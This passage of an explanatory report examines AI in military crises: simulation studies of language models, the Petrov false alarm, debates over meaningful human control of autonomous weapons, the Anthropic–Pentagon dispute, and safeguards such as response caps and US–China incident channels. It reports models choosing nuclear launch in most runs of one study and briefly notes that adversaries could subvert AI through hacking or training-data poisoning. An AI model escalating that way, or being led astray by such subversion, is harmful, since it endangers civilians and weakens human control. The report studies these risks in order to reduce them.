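| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
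| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses for a real nuclear-armed state | Chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |

These rates measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. A military would have to test the model with its own prompts, documents and tools. It would also need to test the people who use the model, because none of the three studies measured whether a leader would follow the advice.

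There is no clear evidence that newer models are more restrained. Opus 4.6 was the most restrained in two of Touchent's three English scenarios, but Sonnet 4.6 launched more often than the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 in all three. None of the studies ran the same test on successive versions of the same model, and none included the newest models available in December 2026.

### Could AI slow a crisis down?

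Most writing on AI and war concentrates on risks such as flash wars rather than on how AI might help states bargain, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Better information could prevent some wars. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 from a war (50 − 10), so any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both than fighting. But if each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects to gain 60 (70 − 10), and no division of 100 can give both that much. Software that helped both sides estimate their chances accurately would make a settlement possible again.

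Drones can help in a similar way. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim called "deterrence by detection", in which drones spot an opponent's preparations early enough for a state to position its forces and discourage an attack. But the same information could make a first strike more tempting. If one side can suddenly locate its opponent's mobile missiles, the opponent may feel pressure to use them before losing them.

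The information also has to be true. Many experts RAND consulted for a separate paper worried that an enemy could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. In the bargaining example, an enemy that made its forces look weaker than they are could recreate the overconfidence that accurate software was supposed to remove.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 20 minutes to check the warning. If software cuts the check to five minutes, leaders have 25 minutes to decide instead of ten. But as with faster targeting, the military may use the saved time to act sooner. If it plans to respond 15 minutes earlier, leaders still have only ten minutes.

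The case for AI is stronger before a crisis, when nobody has to act on its answers immediately. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated runs of future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at stake. The strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay argues that leaders could use such simulations to find out where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it.

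Keay found similar patterns in exercises with human players. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he drew on human exercises to design the simulations and gave the model wargaming material. Still, a planner could use a simulation to find a dangerous possibility and then look for independent evidence of it. A wrong answer at that stage would waste some staff time, but during a missile alert it could contribute to a war.

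### What did Stanislav Petrov's judgment add?

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the Soviet bunker where Stanislav Petrov was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. The word "Launch" appeared on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the alert.

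Petrov later said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also had doubts about the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack.

A rough calculation shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about 1% of alarms would be real. If only one in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually showed only a few, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about 1 in 5,000. Petrov did not do this arithmetic, but he drew on knowledge of how a war might start, which the warning system did not take into account.

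The Petrov case is a single event, and it is famous because he was right, so it doesn't prove that people should check machines, though it is often told as if it did. An officer with the same doubts would also have dismissed a real attack that began with five missiles. The crew of the Vincennes were human too, and they mistook an airliner for an attacker. Petrov also had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors might have doubted it, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war.

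Petrov's doubts would also be harder to justify with a more reliable warning system. If false alarms happened on only one night in a million, about 91% of alarms would be real. Even after allowing for the small number of missiles, the chance of a real attack would be about 17%. An officer might still be right to call it a false alarm, but would be taking a far greater risk than Petrov did, perhaps with no more time to decide.

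## What makes human control meaningful?

Petrov could judge the alarm because he knew something about how a nuclear war might start and had a few minutes to think. Other people approve a machine's output without that knowledge or time. Campaigners introduced the term "meaningful human control" to distinguish these situations, and people have disagreed since 2013 about what it requires.

### Article 36 and British drone policy

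In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described a drone that looks for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on its own. The ministry thought this would be legal if the drone's software could properly assess the laws of war.

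Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a promise of human control means little if it covers only setting the parameters of a weapon's mission, because somebody always does that. The organisation asked for meaningful control over individual attacks. Operators and planners would need to know about the target area, why a particular object had been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result. One attack could include several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to make further attacks that needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

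The idea of meaningful human control has since spread to medicine and driverless cars, according to Wood (2026). UN negotiators now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement". Wood suspects that some states found "meaningful human control" too political, but he thinks the idea has survived.

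### Four accounts of control

Article 36 assessed human control at the level of the individual attack, and other campaigners took a similar view. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo to diplomats from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners were by then using the standard to define the weapons they wanted to ban.

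Wood calls this kind of standard "a ban in disguise". He says it would also rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, because these often have to fire before anyone could consider the target. Article 36 had already noted in its 2013 paper that people defend such systems as lawful because the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs.

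Wood bases his own account on that defence. In it, people control a weapon through limits they set before launch, and nobody has to watch the weapon follow them. A short-range weapon cannot reach a distant city, for example, and a timer can switch it off after an hour. Users also choose what its sensors look for. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

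The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test with two conditions in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, which include plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. They concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require or adjust to everything that matters morally around them.

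Wood answers with the example of a thermostat that keeps his office comfortable for him. If he forgets that a visiting colleague falls ill in the cold, the thermostat will not respond to that reason for turning up the heat, but he still controls it and is at fault. Likewise, he says, a man who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally, even though he does not control where each bullet lands. The examples show that a person can have control and use it badly, so control in Wood's sense gives bystanders little assurance of safety.

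*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes control as something people exercise throughout a system's development and use. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is in the loop, because the phrase sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and ignores the people who shaped the system earlier. The answer also depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) also considers the whole life of a system. On this view, designers, testers, commanders and operators would each hold part of the control.

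### A bulldozer in the search area

One case shows how far these accounts differ. Suppose an army has a loitering version of Wood's anti-tank weapon. It circles over a valley for two hours and attacks any tank it detects. An afternoon survey finds enemy tanks in the valley and no bulldozers. At 6 p.m. another of the army's units bombs a command post in a village there, and the building next door collapses. At 8 p.m. a commander who has the survey, but no report of the bombing, lawfully launches the weapon. An hour later, rescuers bring a bulldozer to dig people out. The weapon classifies the bulldozer as a tank and destroys it.

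If meaningful control requires people to control each attack, they did not have it here. Nobody knew why the weapon had picked that object, and nobody acted to attack it. The conclusion would be the same if the weapon had hit a real tank, because this standard depends on how an attack comes about, not on its result. A defender of the army could count the whole two-hour search as one attack, but the rescuers' arrival is the kind of change after which Article 36 wanted people to reconsider.

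On Wood's account, the commander kept control because the weapon stayed in the valley, operated only within the two hours, and attacked an object that matched its target description. If the commander had known about the collapsed building and launched anyway, Wood would presumably call that negligent use of a weapon that was under control.

The weapon clearly fails the tracking condition, because the commander had a strong reason not to attack rescuers and the weapon did not respond to it. Tracing is harder to judge. The commander understood that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks, and the other unit knew that a building had collapsed, but nobody knew both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require understanding by "one or more relevant human persons", which does not settle whether that understanding can be split between two people. But they hold that control requires both conditions,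 so by their account the failure of tracking alone means that people had lost control.

If control is spread over many people, how we judge it depends on what each of them did. The designers may have given the weapon no way to receive a recall order. The testers may have recorded the confusion with bulldozers or missed it. The army had no procedure for telling the launching unit about the 6 p.m. strike. Control was then incomplete, and the obvious fix is to make sure that message gets sent. This answer is the most useful to the army but also the easiest to abuse, because each group can say that another group was responsible for the missing part.

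### When approval is only nominal

The army might respond by adding an operator who must approve each target. If the screen shows a blurred outline labeled "tank" and allows ten seconds to decide, the operator will probably approve the bulldozer too. This arrangement requires a positive human action but gives the operator very little information. In a briefing for British members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that meaningful control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

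Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that armed forces have accepted weak forms of control for decades. Her evidence comes from decision-support software, loitering munitions and air-defence systems, which 89 states operate. As designers automated air defence, its operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors, who often have only seconds to decide. This role became normal because states kept building and using weapons that way, without any treaty establishing it. Bode thinks such practices now define how much human control counts as enough. If she is right, a government can sincerely promise human control while committing itself to very little.

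Outsiders may be unable to find out which kind of control a military used. In 2021 a UN panel reported that in 2020 forces affiliated with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a loitering munition, to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions. But Bode found that STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes, so the weapon could have been used either way.

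When control is only nominal, the wrong person can also be blamed. If an operator approves the attack on the bulldozer, investigators may blame only the operator, even though designers chose the display and commanders chose the ten-second limit. Investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain most, although his ship's identification equipment had failed. It is unfair to hold people responsible for not knowing facts they had no chance to learn, so Article 36's demands for accountability and information belong together.

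Wood insists that weapons run processes and do not make decisions, so responsibility stays with people rather than the machine. This does not settle which people are responsible.

### Can people set control in advance if the surroundings react?

Limits on place, time and target rest on assumptions about what the weapon will find there, and an army's own strikes can make those assumptions false. Suppose a bulldozer normally has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the valley in any hour, but a 1 in 5 chance after a strike brings down a building. Over a two-hour flight, the risk rises from the 0.2% the commander accepted to 36% (1 − 0.8²), even though the limits on the weapon haven't changed. Cutting the flight to 15 minutes would reduce the new risk to about 5.4%, which is still 27 times what the commander accepted. An enemy could also cause such a change on purpose, for example by parking tanks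 beside the rescue work.

Wood's argument assumes that weapons do not learn while in use, because if they did, their users could no longer rely on the rules they had set. This assumption covers only changes in the weapon, but software that never changes can still produce an unexpected attack when its surroundings react, as happened with the drone in the valley. Wood's account seems to need a similar assumption about the surroundings, either that they will not react much while the weapon is active or that no likely reaction would make the limits unsafe.

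Wood replies that armies have always used weapons they cannot call back. Anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves after launch all strike after their users' last chance to intervene, and wind can push a shell off course. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users intend, from "will-offloading" ones, and argues that a weapon with well-chosen limits extends its users' will even when nobody can intervene.

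Wood also concedes that precautions will probably have to increase with the time and distance between launch and impact. A shell that flies for one minute gives people little time to react, and firing it does not change the wind. Two hours is long enough for rescuers, enemy soldiers and other machines to arrive. His argument is therefore convincing for short flights over places that change slowly, but gets weaker the longer a weapon loiters.

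In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes making such advance decisions more carefully through "advance control directives", in which people would deliberate about a weapon's future actions and authorise them beforehand. These resemble advance care directives, in which patients write down which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. The approach could suit events too fast for people to follow, as well as long, quiet missions during which supervisors lose concentration. Devitt also suggests changing the tempo of simulations before an operation, so that people engage with situations they might not be able to follow in real time.

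A directive for the valley might say that permission to attack lapses if anyone bombs the area after the survey. This directive would have kept the weapon on the ground at 8 p.m. if somebody had told the commander about the bombing. If the bombing happened after launch, the weapon would need a radio link or its own way to detect the explosion. The main benefit is that commanders would have to write down the assumptions behind their permission, so other people could check them. But a directive cannot cover a change that nobody imagined. Doctors and relatives can interpret an unclear care directive at the bedside, but nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact.

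### The American standard

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". People can exercise that judgment before launch, so the directive does not require them to approve each target. As Wood notes, it also requires that trained operators be able to readily understand the system, see its status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

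The word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to vary, which makes sense because a ship under missile attack has less time than a commander planning a search over a village. However, the directive sets no general minimum, so outsiders can't easily tell when the Pentagon has fallen below the standard. The commander in the bulldozer case might well meet the standard, having based the decision to launch on a survey made the same day.

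DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control, though disjointedly, and should adopt it openly for AI that helps develop, select or attack targets. He sees a gap in the current rules for target development, which is much of what decision-support systems are used for.

The directive is a policy, not a law passed by Congress, so the department can change it. A revision was due by 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has finished it.

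### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The question of who sets the limits became practical in 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

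Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to summarise what happened next. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts over risks such as spying or sabotage.

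The government's main reason is that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, which said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, says a company embedded in military systems cannot expect "a private veto over lawful operations". The department also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform tasks the military needed.

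Anthropic refused because it was concerned that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for keeping safety limits on Claude and had not followed the required procedures. It also argued that the department was contradicting itself by wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

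Anthropic's contract terms were a blunt form of control at the supply stage. A company that does not see individual missions can only keep its model out of a whole class of weapons, including any that a military would use under strict limits. Allowing "any lawful use" would leave those limits to the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can revise. Officials do answer to elected leaders, as Thayer stresses, unlike a company's executives.

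The unpredictability of language models is a reason to be careful about using a supplier's model inside military systems and also a reason not to let the model select targets without supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges at a hearing in May suggested that this unpredictability gave the government grounds for concern. Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

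Two federal courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged there. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record supporting them "slim". She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

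On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

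## Which safeguards could interrupt a feedback loop?

A supplier's contract can keep a model out of a weapon, but it cannot interrupt a feedback loop once the weapon is in use and an enemy is reacting to it. Other safeguards can act on the loop itself by shrinking each response, lengthening the time between responses, loosening the links between machines, or limiting how long and how widely a weapon operates. Loops that run through data need separate safeguards because the harm comes from what an army records.

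### Caps on the size of a response

Suppose two automated military systems each answer an attack with 1.2 times the force they received. If one side limits its system to two units of force per response, the other will answer with at most 2.4 units. The exchange stops growing, but the two sides keep trading 2 and 2.4 units until somebody intervenes or runs out of ammunition. To make the exchange die out, the first side would have to answer with less than about 0.83 times the force it received (1 ÷ 1.2), or cap its total force as well as its force per response.

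A military can cap the number of shots a system fires without human approval. A ship's system, for example, might fire four missiles on its own and then need permission to fire more. Scharre favours combining machine speed with human flexibility in this way, which he calls "centaur" warfighting, but he tells militaries to weigh the safety they gain against the possible disadvantage of keeping a person involved. That disadvantage is greatest in a mass attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, the ship's survival depends on how fast somebody approves the other 16 shots. An enemy who knew the threshold could use up the four automatic shots by sending cheap decoys first.

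American stockbrokers have had to set limits on their automated trading since 2011, but these limits can fail. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the controls that could block orders. A limit on a weapon should therefore be built into the part that releases the missile, where faulty targeting software cannot bypass it.

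Neither Payne's simulated crises nor the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues compared capped with uncapped responses. The case for caps on weapons is based on the arithmetic of feedback loops and on experience in markets, not on a published trial between opposing forces.

### Pauses between responses

One side can slow a feedback loop by pausing before it responds, because every cycle passes through its forces. No outside authority can halt both sides in a war the way the Chicago exchange halted trading for five seconds during the flash crash. But if one side waits ten minutes before each response and the other answers within a second, ten responses, five from each side, take about 50 minutes instead of ten seconds. The pause doesn't change how much each response amplifies the last, so the growth resumes unless people use the time to find out what happened and change the response.

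A ten-minute pause works only if the opponent waits for a reply before acting again. An opponent who keeps firing can attack for ten minutes without a response. A sensible pause would therefore delay counterattacks but leave missile defence switched on. Even then, a mobile launcher can fire and drive away before the ten minutes are up.

A pause can also make a loop worse if people see it coming. In January 2016 China began stopping share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on the first and fourth trading days. The regulator then suspended the rule, saying that investors had rushed to sell as the limits approached. A military pause that starts when fighting reaches a certain intensity could likewise give both sides a reason to fire as much as possible beforehand.

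### Separate sensors and varied designs

Petrov could more easily defend his doubts about the Soviet satellite alarm because ground radar had not confirmed it. American nuclear warning relies on the same principle, called dual phenomenology, in which two different kinds of sensor should agree before anyone treats an attack as real. During the 1979 false alarm, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected anything.

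Suppose two kinds of sensor each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same night about once in a million nights. But if one in 100 false alarms has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a corrupted database, joint false alarms become about 11 times as common. Two screens that draw on the same data therefore give much less protection than they seem to.

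Requiring two sensors to agree also has military drawbacks. If each independently detects 95% of real attacks, they will both detect only about 90% of them, and an enemy can delay the response by jamming just one sensor.

Using several different designs can reduce the risk that every copy of a weapon will fail at once. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how well this works, using 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The versions were written independently at two universities, and each was run through a million test cases. They failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, apparently because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Using several designs can still keep some flaws from affecting a whole fleet, but the military has to buy, test and repair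 each design, and having more designs creates more combinations that might interact badly.

The interaction between opposing forces is the hardest part of a loop to interrupt, because each side controls only its own systems. An army can at least forbid its systems to fire merely because another machine has switched on a radar or launched something that is heading elsewhere. The software could still warn the crew and track the object. The drawback is that the enemy gains the seconds or minutes the crew spend deciding, which matters most if the radar is guiding an attack.

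### Limits on area, time and ammunition

Some limits reduce the harm a feedback loop can cause without changing its gain or delay. Scharre compares a driverless car on a closed track with the same car on crowded city streets, where the same fault could endanger far more people. Restricting a weapon's search area similarly reduces the number of people a fault can endanger.

Ammunition limits help most when many copies of a system share a fault. In the earlier example, ten launchers with the same fault fired about 80 missiles before a single command stopped them. If each launcher could fire only two missiles without new approval, the total would be 20 even if nobody noticed the problem.

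The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines sets a time limit by requiring drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. A 1996 protocol covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup that deactivates the mine, for instance when its battery runs down, must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. Engineers can test mines against these limits. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, about 3,000 mines would have to shut down without a single failure to support the one-in-1,000 limit.

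An enemy who learns these limits can plan around them by parking launchers just outside the area or keeping tanks under cover until the weapons expire. Self-deactivation after a lost radio link poses a harder problem, because an enemy can then disable a drone by jamming the link, but if the drone carries on, the same jamming prevents its operator from stopping it. A timer that stops new attacks after a few minutes without contact is a compromise. It makes jamming less useful to the enemy than an immediate shutdown would, and gives the drone less opportunity to do harm than if it carried on indefinitely.

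### Remedies for data loops

Analysts could not compare detections per flight in the two districts because the drone always flew to the first. Random sampling would occasionally send it to the second. Suppose the army picks the district at random on one flight in ten and follows the software on the rest. The second district then gets five flights out of 100 on average. This diverts few flights, but it gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate there. If each flight over the second district had a one in five chance of detecting anything, five flights would find nothing about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The army would need 14 flights there for a 95% chance of at least one detection.

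Random sampling, unlike a fixed limit, is hard for an enemy to exploit. Los Angeles International Airport has used software since 2007 to randomize police checkpoints and dog patrols so that attackers cannot learn the schedule. But an army cannot attack people at random to see who was a fighter, the way a bank can grant a few loans at random to see who repays. It can randomize only where it looks and which past decisions it checks.

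Checking past strikes requires evidence that does not come from the system that proposed them. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation. They found that one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times what the coalition acknowledged. The investigation did not concern AI, but it shows how far an armed force's records can differ from evidence on the ground. Software trained on those records would have learned that strikes almost never killed civilians.

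An army can't realistically investigate every strike fully in a large war, but it could investigate a random sample. If investigators examine 100 strikes out of 1,000 and find that 20 hit the wrong target, the true share is probably between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to refute a claim of 95% accuracy. Investigators should not see the system's confidence score beforehand, since it might influence them. Sending them into contested territory is dangerous, and the other side may remove weapons or plant evidence before they arrive.

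The database should also record separately what the software recommended, what the operator decided and what investigators later found. Developers should use only the investigators' findings as the correct answers in training. This leaves fewer labels to train on, because 1,000 approvals might yield only 100 usable ones. Each planted or mistaken label then has more influence on the next version.

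Ensign and colleagues found that their correction worked in simulated policing, and Valdrighi's team got good results in simulated lending. Neither test included an opponent trying to corrupt the data, so the results only partly support using these remedies in war.

### Restraint in combat and in a crisis

An enemy that can predict a system's limits can send decoys to use up its free shots, attack during a pause or park launchers outside the boundary. A military therefore has good reason to keep those limits secret or vary them in combat.

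During a crisis, predictable restraint can benefit both sides. Suppose a government fears that a border incident will trigger a large automated attack. It expects losses of 100 if it waits and is attacked, none if it waits and is not attacked, and 30 if it strikes first. If it thinks an attack is 40% likely, waiting has an expected loss of 40, so striking first looks better. If it believes that the other side has capped automatic responses and lowers its estimate to 20%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 20, and waiting becomes the better choice.

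The cap need not weaken deterrence much, because it applies only to what machines do by themselves, and leaders can still order a larger response later. But they do give up the threat that nobody will hesitate, which the players in RAND's wargame wanted to convey.

It is difficult to make the other side believe in the limit. An opponent cannot inspect a software setting, but may be able to see that a launcher carries two missiles instead of 16. A government could also promise restraint in peacetime and abandon it if war begins, though reloading the launchers would then look like preparation for an attack. An aggressor might also exploit the restraint by taking many small steps that each fall below the threshold for a strong reply.

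### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Navies have agreed to limit dangerous behaviour while remaining rivals. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships regularly shadowed and obstructed one another, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972 to limit such behaviour.

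The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement limits how the two navies behave, but not the number or type of their ships. Ships that watch the other side must keep a safe distance, and crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Captains use agreed signals to explain their manoeuvres, and each side gives three to five days' warning of dangerous exercises on the high seas. The navies also meet every year to discuss incidents. The ban on simulated attacks removes a common trigger for escalation, the distance rule gives crews more time to react, and the annual meetings act as a slow damping loop.

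Observers generally regard the agreement as a success, but relations between the countries were already improving in 1972, so it is hard to say how much of the later calm it produced. The agreement also covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Horowitz and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The agreement would apply mainly at sea and in the air, and would aim to prevent accidental escalation and reduce uncertainty about whether a person intended what an autonomous system did.

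The 1972 negotiators could leave "safe distance" to a captain's judgement, but a programmer has to give a drone something more exact. If the rule were 500 metres, every drone in the fleet would consistently keep that distance, so an enemy boat could herd the drones away from an area by approaching them, just as it could exploit any other fixed limit. Drones also let a government blame a deliberate provocation on a software fault, and its rival might refuse to believe a genuine fault. Sharing technical records after an incident would help, but the records might reveal how the drone works.

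### Confidence-building measures

Agreements like the one from 1972 are one kind of confidence-building measure. Puscas describes these measures as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or preventing escalation, and says they have included verification, military constraints and exchanges of information. Her UNIDIR report maps the risks that such measures for AI would have to address, but she leaves proposals for the measures themselves to a second phase of the project with governments and other groups.

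The three types differ in how well they suit software. A constraint such as keeping armed drones away from a border is fairly easy to observe. Verification is much harder, because a military can change the code after the inspectors leave. Information exchange lies in between. Two states could explain how they test their systems, or announce trials in advance, without revealing exactly when a weapon fires.

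### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where China's State Council wrote "AI". The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

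Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the talks. In a speech on 10 November, he said that either government could use the channel to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported. The published remarks gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

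The emergency AI notification system that the U.S. plans to propose to China could plausibly have a military use, though it may not have been designed with weapons in mind. Bessent told Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological threats. A Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, warns that one side could mistake a system's malfunction for a deliberate attack. She recommends joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

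A warning does not slow the machines. One that takes 20 minutes to reach someone who can change the orders could help in an exchange that lasts for hours, but not in one that lasts ten seconds. Warnings would therefore be more useful alongside enforced pauses. Sending one is also risky, because an honest warning reveals to a rival that a system is faulty, and the rival may suspect a trick.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting, which focused on military uses, a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. An incident channel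 would need both technical experts to explain what the software did and political officials to decide how to respond.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The word "major" could also exclude a small automated clash that starts a larger exchange.

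The US and Chinese armed forces also plan a memorandum on crisis communications, separate from the AI channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Disagreements within the US administration were slowing the memorandum in mid-November, according to Tserkovny's *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (2026, in Russian), which cites the South China Morning Post. It is not yet clear which of the two channels officials would use if a software fault made a drone fire on a ship.

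## What rules have disarmament bodies proposed, and where do states stand?

An incident channel helps two governments deal with an accident after it happens, while other proposals would restrict the weapons beforehand. States have discussed such restrictions for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. The convention restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol.

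UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, and in 2023 he recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA. States will miss that date because the current talks run until 2028.

### How does the consensus rule work?

CCW members decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects to it. If five states each object to a different pair of clauses in a ten-clause draft, all ten clauses fail, even though only one state objects to each.

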